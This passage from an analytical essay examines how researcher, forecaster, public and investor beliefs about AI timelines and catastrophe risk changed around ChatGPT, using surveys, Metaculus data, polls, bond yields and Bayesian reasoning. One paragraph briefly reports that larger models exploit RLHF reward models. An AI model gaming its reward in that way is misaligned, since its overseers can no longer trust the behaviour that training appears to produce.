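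| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, median | 5% | 5% | 5% | – |
| Extremely bad outcome, mean | – | 14% | 9% | – |
| Extinction or similar, median | – | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Extinction or similar, mean | – | 15.7% | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Share who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% | 72% |

The 5% for 2016 comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the original report on that survey. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, but the median probability given to an extremely bad outcome stayed the same and the mean fell. The share of researchers who gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. Answers to the direct question hardly changed, although only 149 people answered it in 2022.

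The median on the direct question, which is the number newspapers quote, then doubled in 2024, but alarm among researchers grew only a little. The mean rose by about two points. Across the three slightly different forms of the question that AI Impacts asked, the share of researchers who answered at least 10% rose from about 47% in 2023 to 51% in 2024. That was enough to double the median because researchers tend to answer in round numbers, with many choosing 5% or 10%, and the median has to reach at least 10% once more than half of them give an answer that high.

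AI Impacts argues in its *FAQ* that its median of at least 5% is robust, because it asked each person in two ways and got similar answers. But people find such small probabilities very hard to estimate. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by nearly a factor of a million depending on how researchers asked, and were far lower when the question included the odds of other unlikely events as examples. When Zhang and colleagues used the same five outcomes in 2019, the median for an extremely bad one was 2%.

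Attitudes to safety changed mainly before ChatGPT. The share of researchers who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority rose by 19 points between 2016 and 2022, and by two points over the following year. The median probability of an extremely good outcome fell from 20% to 10% between 2016 and 2022, and then stayed there. Researchers therefore became more cautious about AI at some point before the summer of 2022, while their forecasts for HLMI hardly moved. The year after, they expected HLMI sooner but were no more pessimistic about the result.

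Researchers' views on what would follow high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) barely changed. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median researcher gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within 30 years.

### Metaculus before and after ChatGPT

The surveys left a gap of more than a year around ChatGPT's release. Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events and can revise their answers at any time, has more frequent data. People often confuse its two popular questions about general AI.

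The harder question asks when someone will announce the first general AI system. The system has to pass a long Turing test, assemble a model car from instructions, answer expert questions in many subjects and write difficult programs. The easier one asks about a "weakly general" system, which has to pass a simpler Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game. These are the median dates from readings that people recorded at the time:

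| Date of reading | General AI | "Weakly general" AI |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 2032 | – |
| October 2021 | 2047 | – |
| April 2022 | 2036 | November 2032 |
| July 2022 | – | March 2029 |
| 9 December 2022 | – | October 2027 |
| 2023 | 2039 | – |
| 2025 | 2031 | – |
| July 2026 | – | August 2028 |

The figures for 2023 and 2025 come from Grace and colleagues, who don't say which question they refer to. The 2023 figure fits only the harder question, since the median for weakly general AI had been 2027 shortly before.

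Much of the fall in the forecast date for weakly general AI came before ChatGPT. The date moved three years and eight months earlier between 19 April and July 2022, and another year and five months earlier between July and 9 December, nine days after ChatGPT came out. Even if ChatGPT caused all of the second shift, it would account for little more than a quarter of the total. During the first, larger shift, DeepMind announced Gato, a single network that could chat, play video games and control a robot arm, and Google published Minerva. Some forecasters may also still have been reacting to PaLM, which had appeared two weeks before the April reading.

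By then, the forecast date for general AI had also moved a long way in both directions. It rose by 15 years in the 14 months after August 2020, when GPT-3 was still the best-known language model. It then fell by 11 years in the next six months, during which InstructGPT, chain-of-thought prompting, PaLM and Chinchilla all appeared. The net change from August 2020 to April 2022 was a delay of four years, so comparing only those two months would miss the fall that began in October 2021.

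The 2023 forecast of 2039 is three years later than the one from April 2022. It is recorded without a month, so it could have been made before or after GPT-4's release. By 2025 the forecast was 2031, only a year earlier than the August 2020 forecast.

The median forecast date for weakly general AI was ten months later in July 2026 than in December 2022. The expected wait still fell from almost five years to about two, so the later date doesn't mean that progress had badly disappointed the forecasters. A median also drifts later as time passes without the event, because the earliest dates drop out. And since the question requires one system to pass a fixed list of tests, part of the remaining wait may be for somebody to run them all.

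The people behind these medians also kept changing. In one month the number of forecasters rose by 25%, which could have moved the median by itself. For example, if 25 people join 100 existing forecasters, and all 25 expect general AI sooner than any of the first 100 do, the new median is the 63rd earliest forecast, which used to be the 38th. If that forecast was three years earlier than the old median, the median moves three years earlier even though nobody has changed their mind.

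This is the most extreme case, and newcomers who expected general AI later than the others would push the median the other way. But Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, so newcomers have more influence than their number alone would give them. People are also more likely to join when AI is in the news. The medians therefore reflect both changes of mind and changes in who was answering, and they can't separate the two on their own.

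### Public opinion

Most people had never forecast anything about AI, so pollsters asked how they felt about it. The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally.

| Date | More concerned | More excited |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 15% |
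| July–August 2023 | 52% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 10% |

Pew carried out the second of these polls in mid-December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and concern had hardly changed since 2021. ChatGPT already had more than a million users, but that was a tiny part of the American public. Concern then rose by 14 points in under eight months, a period that included Bing's threats, GPT-4 and the open letter. It stayed near the new level for the next two years. Both o1 and DeepSeek's R1 came out between the last two polls, and concern did not rise.

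The Pew question covers everything from job losses to false information, so it doesn't measure fear of catastrophe. In April 2023, shortly after GPT-4 and the open letter, YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were that AI could cause the end of the human race, and 46% said they were very or somewhat concerned. In October 2025, a YouGov poll for Yahoo News asked 1,770 American adults how *likely* AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% said somewhat or very likely (SmarterArticles, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026).

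The difference between 46% and 53% doesn't measure a trend, because someone can be concerned about an event she considers unlikely, and "somewhat likely" could mean 10% to one person and 60% to another. In the same 2025 poll, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, so most of the public had not concluded that AI was useless or simply bad.

Experts and the public also disagreed about the likely benefits. In a 2025 Pew comparison cited in Portfolio, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of American adults. Most researchers in the AI Impacts surveys were also hopeful. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones.

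### Bond yields around model releases

Survey answers cost nothing to give, while investors who misjudge the future lose money. If investors came to expect that AI would transform the economy or destroy it, long-term interest rates should change. In a standard model the real interest rate is approximately

r = ρ + h + γg − ½γ²σ²

Here ρ is people's impatience, h is the yearly chance of a catastrophe that would make savings worthless, g is the expected growth of consumption, σ is the uncertainty about that growth, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or to die soon, which raises interest rates. For example, if γ is 1 and expected growth rises from 2% to 5% a year, the interest rate rises by three percentage points. A 1% yearly chance of catastrophe adds one more. Greater uncertainty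 about growth lowers the rate, because people save more as a precaution.

Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, used an *event study*, which compares prices before and after known dates, to measure how American bond yields changed around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. The changes were large and statistically significant, mostly on long-term bonds. Yields on ordinary government bonds, inflation-protected government bonds and company bonds typically fell and stayed lower for weeks.

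In their model, a fall of this kind means that investors lowered their growth forecasts or gave a lower probability to extreme outcomes, which include both human extinction and extreme economic abundance. Changes in uncertainty about growth did not seem to explain the result. Bond investors appear to have moved in the opposite direction from the researchers, whose forecast date for HLMI became 18 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and December 2024.

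The two results can still be consistent. An event study measures only the difference between a release and what investors had expected. If investors had expected a very strong model and got a merely good one, yields should fall even though AI had improved. The study also leaves out ChatGPT, so it can't show how investors responded to the release that drew the most attention.

Other news is a more serious problem, because bond yields also respond to inflation, central banks and financial crises, any of which can move yields during the weeks that a release's effect lasts. OpenAI released GPT-4 four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, when investors were pushing yields down by buying government bonds for safety. Averaging over several releases reduces this problem, but there were too few major releases in two years to remove it.

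## What people gave as their reasons for changing their minds

Survey dates and bond yields show that beliefs moved, but not why. Several well-known people publicly explained why they had changed their minds about AI, mostly between December 2022 and August 2023. Some cited a fact that was new at the time. Others cited a fact that had been public for months or years, but which they had missed or dismissed. Others said that something they already believed had begun to feel real. A new fact can justify a change of mind even in someone who has followed the research closely. An old fact can only fill a gap in a person's knowledge or correct a mistake, and a feeling may not do either.

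### When a belief starts to feel real

Joe Carlsmith says he had little to learn from the models of early 2023. He had followed the research, expected language models to improve quickly, and had no theory of why progress would slow. Yet when he first used one of the new models, he had a gut reaction, as if to a fire alarm. The model did not surprise him much at the level of explicit belief, and he thinks it should not have.

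Carlsmith uses the phrase "noticing your non-confusion", borrowed from an acquaintance, Trevor Levin, for realising that you had the information all along but your gut feeling had not reflected it. His oddest example is about whether we live in a computer simulation. In 2022 a friend remarked to him that intelligent agents would soon be living in simulations, and he agreed. In April 2023 he opened a paper in which researchers put 25 AI agents into a small game world, where the agents organised a Valentine's Day party. His gut feeling shifted towards the idea that he was in a simulation himself, although he would already have given a very high probability to seeing such a paper one day.

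Bayes' theorem sets a limit on how much an expected observation can do. Since no hypothesis can make an observation more than 100% likely,

P(H | E) ≤ P(H) / P(E)

If Carlsmith had given that paper a 95% chance of appearing, its appearance could have raised a 20% belief to 21% at most. Likewise, someone who had given models as good as GPT-4 an 80% chance, and an AI catastrophe a 10% chance, could have raised their estimate of a catastrophe to 12.5% at most just from seeing those models.

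Carlsmith also found a mistake in his own published forecast. In a 2021 report he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that people would build the relevant kind of advanced, agentic systems by then at 65%. If practically all the risk comes from such systems, the risk once they exist is

5% / 65% ≈ 8%

He was therefore predicting that when he saw machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he would feel about 92% sure that all would be well. On reflection, he expected to be much more frightened than that. If he had expected to put the risk at 25% by then, for instance, his 2021 estimate should have been about 16%. The person in his GPT-6 example makes the same mistake when she reports 18% instead of 42%. He more than doubled his 5% estimate soon after the report came out. He allows that worrying evidence may have reached him in the meantime,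 but thinks he may simply have been wrong, in which case he thinks it best to say "oops" and move on.

He argues for trusting his later, more frightened reaction partly because he had seen more by then, and partly because believing something is different from realising it. He writes that a journalist may have the correct casualty count, but a soldier on the ground knows what a casualty means. Similarly, everyone knows they will die, but a patient looking at her own scans seems to learn it again.

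These examples don't fully support Carlsmith's argument. The soldier knows better than the journalist how bad a casualty is, but not how many there were. Similarly, seeing an AI system up close could teach someone how terrible a catastrophe would be without teaching her how likely it is. The nervous flyer in Carlsmith's own counterexample is aboard the aeroplane but has learned nothing about crash rates from being there. Unlike flying, using an AI model does provide evidence about the probability, because it shows what the model can do. But someone who had already predicted those capabilities would learn little more from using it.

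Seeing an advance up close can also make people too calm. Carlsmith notes that when a machine passes a coding interview, people are still in the same apartment with the same back pain, so it no longer seems like the frightening event they had imagined. He thinks people should trust a calmer future self as much as a more frightened one.

Others reported the same gap between their forecasts and their feelings. After ChatGPT came out, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people worry about AI, wrote that it had hardly changed the year in their forecast, because they had seen other language models, but had made short timelines feel much more real. The user's estimate already reflected the evidence, so they made no error of probability by leaving it almost unchanged when their feelings caught up with it.

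### Abilities that people had missed

In December 2022 the forecaster Matthew Barnett said in an online discussion that ChatGPT had changed his mind more than almost any other result from a language model. When he had asked several earlier models for dialogue on OpenAI's test page, the replies were often incoherent or full of stock phrases, and they reminded him of Meta's much weaker BlenderBot. He concluded from ChatGPT that he had underrated what the right prompt or fine-tuning could do, and that GPT-3 was stronger than he had thought.

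Barnett mostly cited something that was already known. The base model behind ChatGPT was months old, and the InstructGPT paper, released in January, had described the effect of tuning. His poor results with earlier models had been weak evidence of their limits, since he may have prompted them badly. But some of what he saw was new to him, because he had used the best of those models for a few days at most before ChatGPT came out.

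Another participant in that discussion drew a different conclusion from much the same observations. His median timeline stayed between 2032 and 2042, but he became more worried. He had expected language models to be too incoherent to improve by reflecting on what they had learned. He therefore thought researchers would have to find a more principled method, which would also make alignment easier. ChatGPT made him suspect that developers could do without such a method.

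Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, left a better record of what he thought beforehand. In June 2022 he published *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter* in The Economist. He and a colleague had asked GPT-3 absurd questions. One was when Egypt had been transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and GPT-3 gave a date. He called its answers "cluelessly clueless", although he found neural networks' progress in general astonishing. He thought machine consciousness was at least decades away, but asked readers not to hold him to that.

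*Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* describes how other people soon tested GPT-3 with a different prompt, which told it that some questions might be nonsense and gave it a phrase to use in reply to those. GPT-3 then rejected many absurd questions. It also rejected some sensible ones, including one about President Warren Harding's great-grandparents, but did better when one tester had it generate 20 answers and keep the best.

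A sceptic in the discussion pointed out that the warning itself makes the task easier. He guessed that a model which has read ordinary text would give a question about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being nonsense, and that the warning raises this to about 1 in 3. To become 80% confident, which is odds of 4, it then needs evidence with a Bayes factor of

4 / (1/9,999) ≈ 40,000 without the warning

4 / (1/2) = 8 with the warning

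A factor of 8 might come from a crude clue, such as two words that rarely occur together, but a factor of 40,000 probably requires some understanding of what countries and bridges are. If this argument is right, GPT-3's success with the warning did not refute Hofstadter. Participants later reported that ChatGPT could handle his questions without any warning, which would be a real advance on the test he had chosen.

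In an interview posted on 29 June 2023, after GPT-4's release, Hofstadter said his core beliefs were collapsing and he thought about AI with terror every day. He guessed that machines might eclipse people within five years, or 20, but said he had no idea. He now felt that systems like GPT-4 had something that deserved the word "I", though a year earlier he had denied that GPT-3 did.

He described a long series of surprises, from Deep Blue's chess victory over Garry Kasparov through Go, translation and poetry, but did not mention his nonsense questions. He also said he would never have expected deep thinking from a network whose signals travel in only one direction. GPT-3 already had the same basic design, so this was not new. Readers of the transcript added that the one-way description is only half true, because a language model reads its own output back before choosing each new word.

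Hofstadter's change of mind was less abrupt than these two documents suggest. Gwern, who posted the transcript as *Douglas Hofstadter Changes His Mind on Deep Learning & AI Risk* (2023), noted that Hofstadter had been saying similar things in private since at least 2014. He also kept some of his criticism. According to The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023), Hofstadter still called it a deep mistake to treat systems that know the world only through text as reliable authorities on it.

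### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's language models, left Google in the spring of 2023 to speak freely about AI. He said in an interview quoted by Fortune (2023) that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. In another interview, PBS's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023), he named three "ingredients" of the change.

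Hinton's first reason was that Google's PaLM could explain why a joke is funny, which had long been his test of whether a machine understands anything. He said PaLM had passed it "a year or two ago". Google announced PaLM in April 2022 and published some of its explanations of jokes at the time. The explanations were good evidence for him because he had chosen the test before he saw the result. But he and anyone else who read the announcement had this evidence well before ChatGPT.

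His second reason was that systems like ChatGPT hold thousands of times more knowledge than any one person, he said, yet have about a trillion connections, while a brain has about 100 trillion. On those figures they store at least 100,000 times as much knowledge per connection, which suggested to him that they have a better way of learning. He could have made a similar argument in 2020, when GPT-3 was answering trivia questions well with 175 billion parameters, less than a 500th of his figure for the brain. The argument also leaves out the amount of training text. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, which would take a person thousands of years to read. A system that stores a lot of knowledge in few connections may still learn much less than a person does from each page. A brain also uses many of its connections for seeing, walking and other things besides general knowledge.

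The third idea came to Hinton only "a couple months ago". Thousands of identical copies of a model can each learn from different data, then share what they learned by copying their connection strengths. He estimated that they can exchange trillions of bits a second, while people manage hundreds through sentences. No release had revealed this. Developers already trained large models across many chips, and people have always been able to copy software exactly. Hinton had drawn a new conclusion from facts he knew, much as Ajeya Cotra had for most of her 2022 revision. His conclusion is also more relevant to how far machines could surpass people than to when they will.

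Hinton told Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, that for 49 of his 50 years in the field he had believed brains were better, and that he had "kind of ignored" the danger to humanity's survival. Wright (2026), a journalist who interviewed Hinton in 1983, writes that the power of today's language models was only vaguely implicit in the approach Hinton was then promoting, and that nobody grasped this until much later.

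When Lazarus pressed Hinton for the probability that AI would wipe out billions of people, Hinton used a rule he attributed to Pascal, which is to say 50% when there are two possibilities and you understand very little about them. The rule would have given the same answer in 2010, so the figure can't show how much the evidence had changed his mind.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, wrote the most detailed account of the period, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, in August 2023. In 2019 he had read a draft of Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*, which argues that people could lose control of superhuman AI. He understood the argument, but human-level AI seemed decades to centuries away, and he still felt good about his work.

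When ChatGPT came out, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed by how rarely it failed. He had not expected machines to master language so soon. GPT-4 then showed clear progress at deliberate reasoning, the ability he thought neural networks lacked. He had argued in his own papers that such reasoning needed ingredients that were still missing, and had been working for over two years on a method that might supply them. But he judged that OpenAI had probably achieved this progress with more computation and training rather than a new design. By the summer he was 90% confident that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years.

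ChatGPT's fluency was only partly new, but GPT-4's reasoning was new evidence even for a specialist, and it counted against a view that Bengio had published. His confidence in his own method was information that few other people had, but it is hard to check, and researchers may tend to overrate their own projects.

Bengio could have become much more worried just by expecting human-level AI sooner, without changing his view of alignment. Suppose that in 2019 he had given it a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, and that he now gave it 90%. His estimate of the risk over 20 years would be nine times higher, even if he thought such a system was no more dangerous than before. Bengio did read more about safety in 2023 and concluded that nobody knows how to guarantee control of an AI agent, but that had been just as true when he read Russell's draft.

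In TIME's *Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio says that he and Hinton reached very similar conclusions without talking to each other. This makes it less likely that one persuaded the other, but their conclusions still aren't independent evidence, because both were reacting to the same few systems after decades in the same field.

### People who moved little

Yann LeCun shared that Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. In January 2023 he called ChatGPT not particularly innovative, and he did not share their alarm. The three had similar training and access to the same research but came to very different conclusions, so the releases alone can't have determined what each of them concluded. LeCun's remark concerned only technical novelty, so it doesn't show whether he had given the earlier work enough weight.

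Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI since the 2000s, said he had not changed his mind. In April 2022, the Metaculus forecast date for general AI moved about five years closer in response to what he called "evidence that didn't move me at all". He considered the shift predictable, and when the date moved again, he said he had predicted it correctly.

Yudkowsky's critics replied that the forecast was so volatile that anyone could have predicted as much. One of them had put an 80% chance on the date falling by five years within three years, and an 85% chance on it rising by five. Both happened within months, as the date went from 2036 in July 2022 to 2043 that September, and later back to 2038. Yudkowsky had also not published a full forecast of his own, so nobody could check whether he had done better than Metaculus.

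If someone didn't change their mind, that doesn't show the evidence was uninformative either, because they may already have been almost certain. A Bayes factor of 4 raises a 50% belief to 80%, but a 99% belief only to 99.7%.

Some people became less worried. In a later discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one user had lowered their estimate of the chance of doom from about 30% to 25%, a Bayes factor of 0.78. GPT-4 had surprised this user mainly by accepting images, but they were more surprised that governments had started to take AI seriously.

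Another user in that discussion said the support of Hinton and Bengio had removed the fear that people worried about AI safety were cranks. This user treated the two men's changes of mind as evidence. That evidence should count for less to someone who has already reacted to ChatGPT and GPT-4, because the two men were partly reacting to the same models.

The same user had become much more optimistic that RLHF could make AI behave reasonably in normal situations, and then had second thoughts. A former DeepMind employee had explained that larger models exploit the reward model more, so developers have to keep collecting new human ratings and retraining it. People who use only the finished chatbot don't see how much of this work went into its good behaviour.

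### How well people know their own reasons

Hinton explained the same change of mind in two interviews within a few days, so his accounts can be compared. When Lazarus asked what had changed, Hinton named only PaLM's explanations of jokes, said that they had "shocked" him, and then gave his conclusion. He compared brains with digital intelligence later in the interview, and Lazarus presented that comparison as central to the change. On PBS, Hinton said he was "slightly shocked" by the explanations and gave them as one of three reasons. The two interviews largely agree, but a reader who saw only his direct answer to Lazarus would think that a joke had changed his mind. A joke is easier to remember and retell than a comparison of connection strengths, which may be why Hinton mentioned the jokes first in both interviews.

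Carlsmith's own judgement also varied. On some days he could not see how AI could turn out well, and on others the argument for catastrophe sounded oddly specific. Katja Grace suggested to him that people can hold only part of their evidence in mind at once, and that this part changes. If she is right, people give the reasons they have in mind when asked, which may not be the ones that did the most to change their beliefs.

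People have even more trouble observing their own motives. Bengio thinks he avoided thinking about the danger before 2023 because taking it seriously meant asking whether his life's work was harmful. His explanation implies that he gave the older arguments too little weight for that reason, rather than because he lacked information. But people who have publicly announced their alarm also have a reputation to protect, and Bengio warns both sides, including himself, about confirmation bias and self-serving bias.

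What people said before they changed their minds is better evidence of their earlier views than what they remember afterward. Carlsmith's 5% estimate, Hofstadter's article and Bengio's papers on missing ingredients all record what each of them thought at the time. The only source for Barnett's earlier opinion of GPT-3 is his recollection after ChatGPT had changed his mind.

### Who speaks in public

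These accounts come from a very unusual group, because famous scientists make the news when they turn against their life's work, and researchers whose views haven't changed have little reason to announce it. Reporters can also make a change of mind sound more dramatic than it was. In May 2023 a BBC headline said that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work, but he denies having said so.

Public accounts can greatly overstate how many researchers changed their minds if those who did are more likely to explain themselves. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 researchers change their minds and 20% of them publicly explain why, while only 1% of the other 900 publicly explain why they didn't. That gives 20 accounts from people who changed their minds and 9 from people who didn't. Over two-thirds of the accounts then describe a change of mind, although only a tenth of the researchers had one.

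Some people probably changed their minds but kept quiet. Hinton told Lazarus that anyone who works for an organisation censors himself, even if the employer makes no demands. At 75, Hinton had less to lose by leaving than younger employees of AI companies did.

The AI Impacts surveys are a partial check on these personal accounts, because they covered thousands of researchers who had not volunteered one. Between 2022 and 2023, the researchers' combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved earlier, as Hinton's and Bengio's did, but their median estimate of the probability of an extremely bad outcome did not change.

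## Whether 2023 corrected earlier neglect or followed attention

Between the summer of 2022 and the end of 2023, AI researchers came to expect powerful AI sooner, the American public became more worried about AI, and several famous scientists announced that they had changed their minds. These changes have at least four possible explanations, which differ in what they imply about how well people had been reasoning.

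### Four explanations

Three of these explanations match observers from the earlier example. *New evidence* explains the newcomer, who was right to take in three years of results at once. *Late correction* explains the neglecter, who should have changed her mind in 2020. *Salience with double counting* explains the double counter, who counted GPT-3 again because ChatGPT astonished him.

A fifth observer illustrates *belated reasoning*. She knew the facts and didn't dismiss them, but she had never worked out what they implied. Geoffrey Hinton's argument about identical copies of a model sharing what they learn was belated reasoning, as were most of Ajeya Cotra's reasons for revising her timeline in August 2022.

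### How a known fact can change a mind

On a strict reading of Bayes' theorem, belated reasoning should have no effect. Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, quotes the argument, which the philosopher Clark Glymour made in 1980. If someone already knows the evidence E, she gives it a probability of 1, whether or not the theory T is true. Then

P(T | E) = P(T) × P(E | T) / P(E) = P(T) × 1 / 1 = P(T)

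and the evidence cannot change her confidence in the theory. Yet scientists argue from known evidence all the time. In 1915 Einstein supported his theory of gravity by showing that it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had established more than half a century earlier. Philosophers call this the *problem of old evidence*.

Garber replies that Einstein did not know at first that his theory implied the oddity, and that discovering this made him more confident in the theory. The problem arises because the standard theory describes a reasoner who immediately sees every logical consequence of her beliefs, which no real person does. Garber thinks not knowing the first prime number above a million should be no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

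Someone could have known in 2020 that GPT-3's loss still followed the scaling curve, roughly what computation cost, and how much large companies spend, without combining these facts. Suppose she combines them in 2023 and finds that, at the 2020 prices Lukas Finnveden assumed, another hundredfold increase in computation would have cost about $130 million, which several companies could afford. If she thinks a cost that low is twice as probable in a world where powerful AI arrives by 2040 as in one where it doesn't, the calculation doubles her odds that it will, even though all the figures date from 2020.

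The exception, Garber says, is a theory built specifically to fit a known fact, because the fit then adds nothing to its credibility. Anyone who constructed a story in 2023 about how GPT-3 led inevitably to ChatGPT should not have become more confident in it because it fitted. Daniel Kokotajlo's story deserves more credit because he wrote it in 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

The rule on expected belief should also apply to reasoning. A person about to think carefully about AI cannot expect to end up more worried. But if she thinks about it only after impressive releases and then looks only for reasons to worry, her worry will grow predictably, even if each argument she finds is valid.

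### How attention can start a correction

Fleisher, in *Fragmentation and Old Evidence*, proposes a different solution to Glymour's problem. On this view, a person's beliefs are divided into fragments and she can access only some of them at any moment, so she can know a fact for years without using it where it matters. Katja Grace similarly suggested to Joe Carlsmith that people hold only part of their evidence in mind at once.

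If this is right, salience can trigger a late correction, so both can explain the same person's change of view. A programmer might remember GPT-3 as a curiosity that wrote funny poems, and never have connected it with her view that machines will not do office work in her lifetime. When ChatGPT drafts one of her emails, she thinks about GPT-3 and that view together and changes her mind. The excitement about ChatGPT explains why she did so in December 2022 rather than in 2020, but the evidence from 2020 justifies much of the change.

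However, a person can't judge from excitement alone how far to update. Excitement about ChatGPT brought someone who had neglected GPT-3 to the right belief, but it took someone who had already counted GPT-3 well past it. Both felt that ChatGPT had revealed something important, so neither could tell from that feeling whether their estimate already included GPT-3. A forecast written down in 2021 would have helped them check.

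Although the four explanations can combine, they lead to different expectations about what else should have happened:

| Explanation | When attention fades | Successive changes of belief | Forecasts made before ChatGPT | People who knew the earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence | belief stays | no predictable direction | as good as the evidence allowed | change little |
| Late correction | belief stays | repeatedly in the same direction | too slow | change a lot if they had neglected it |
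| Salience with double counting | belief tends to fall back | too far, then back | about right | change again, and too far |
| Belated reasoning | belief stays | no predictable direction | limited by what people had worked out | can change a lot at any time |

### Whether beliefs fell back

The shifts of 2023 mostly did not reverse. The researchers' date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was earlier again in December 2024, public concern stayed near its 2023 level, and the expected wait for weakly general AI on Metaculus was shorter in 2026 than at the end of 2022. If salience had been the whole explanation, some of these shifts should clearly have reversed.

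Attention to AI never really faded, since o1 and DeepSeek's R1 gave people new reasons to notice it. The closest thing to a quiet spell was the period after GPT-4 when no other model clearly overtook it. Pew's August 2024 poll, near the end of that period, found concern almost unchanged from a year earlier. AI Impacts did not survey researchers between October 2023 and December 2024, so its surveys would have missed any dip in their expectations during those months.

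Reactions to old news can also last. In May 1998 a Sunday article in the New York Times reported that two drugs owned by a small company, EntreMed, had made tumours in mice disappear. According to the Los Angeles Times' *EntreMed Stock Rides Wave of Optimism About 2 Drugs*, the shares had traded at $12 on the Friday, touched $85 on the Monday and closed at $51.81. EntreMed's finance chief said that the article had made more people aware of the research and that there were no new findings. Nature had published results on one of the drugs more than five months earlier, and newspapers, including the New York Times, had covered them then. That earlier news raised the share price by 28%, while the Sunday article raised it by about 330%.

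The shares closed above $30 in each of the three following weeks, so the reaction shrank but did not disappear. That leaves open whether investors had undervalued the research in November or overvalued it in May. The same question arises about 2023, and showing that a belief lasted doesn't settle it.

Reversals seem to be common across many stories, not only in one famous case. In a 2011 study of American shares, the economist Paul Tetlock measured how closely each news story resembled earlier stories about the same company. Prices moved less on repeated news, but those moves tended to reverse partly over the following week.

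The fact that beliefs did not fall back should therefore count only modestly against salience. If salience, constantly renewed by new releases, had a 50% chance of producing a visible fall by 2025, and the other explanations had a 10% chance, then seeing no fall multiplies the odds of salience by 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56.

### What repeated changes in one direction show

Someone who shortens her timeline after every release may be perfectly rational, but when many people keep revising in the same direction across many questions, the pattern indicates underreaction. If forecasters can predict their next revision, they should make it now.

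*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) illustrates this with a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe. Each day without one raises his chances slightly. Similarly, suppose a person gives a 50% chance that AI progress will continue for ten years without stalling, and thinks a stall is equally likely in any year that progress reaches. Her estimate should rise to 54% after one good year, 57% after two, and 71% after five. There is a 50% chance that she will raise her estimate ten years in a row without making a mistake, because each small rise is balanced by the risk that a stall would have reduced it to zero.

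Augenblick and Rabin also offer a more general test. *Movement* is the sum of the squared changes in a person's probability, p. *Uncertainty* is p × (1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. They prove that a correct reasoner's movement must on average equal the reduction in her uncertainty, whatever kind of evidence she receives. People are probably overreacting if they keep changing their minds without becoming more certain, and underreacting if they become very certain with little movement.

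Take someone whose probability that powerful AI will arrive by 2040 goes from 30% to 50%, then to 40%, then to 60%:

movement = 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.09

uncertainty reduction = 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.6 × 0.4 = −0.03

A forecaster can change her mind three times and end up less certain than when she started without having overreacted. If she reasons correctly, the total movement in her beliefs, measured as the sum of squared changes, has to match the reduction in her uncertainty only on average, over all the ways events could have gone. She will sometimes receive good news, then bad news, then good news. Augenblick and Rabin give an upper limit on how often a correct reasoner's total movement can be large by the time a question is settled. For someone who starts at 30%, the total would have to exceed about 2.5 before one could reject correct reasoning with 95% confidence, which would take more than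 60 swings of 20 percentage points each.

The test can even give the wrong answer when applied to a single path. Any one change that starts from 50% has equal movement and uncertainty reduction, so the neglecter's jump to 83% looks normal. The double counter's jump from 80% to 95% has a movement of only 0.02 and an uncertainty reduction of 0.11, which looks like underreaction. His mistake would show up only across many cases, including those in which later events forced him to reverse his revision.

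The test also cannot be used on most of the data about AI, because it needs the probability of an event that will either happen or not, and AI Impacts and Metaculus mainly report dates. Dates have no fixed scale, and Augenblick and Rabin prove that a correct reasoner's estimates of such a quantity can be very likely to swing wildly. They also advise against trusting the main version of the test until the data contain a total movement of at least 3, equivalent to 300 changes of ten percentage points.

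Augenblick and Rabin did have enough data on political forecasts. Between 2011 and 2014, more than 3,000 forecasters gave and updated probabilities for nearly 300 world events, and their beliefs moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. So regular forecasters tend to overreact somewhat. The Metaculus date for general AI swung far in both directions before ChatGPT, which would fit that tendency. The researchers' date for HLMI hardly moved for six years and then jumped, which looks more like neglect followed by correction. But each is only one series, and the people giving the forecasts kept changing in both.

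### Weak evidence and strong evidence

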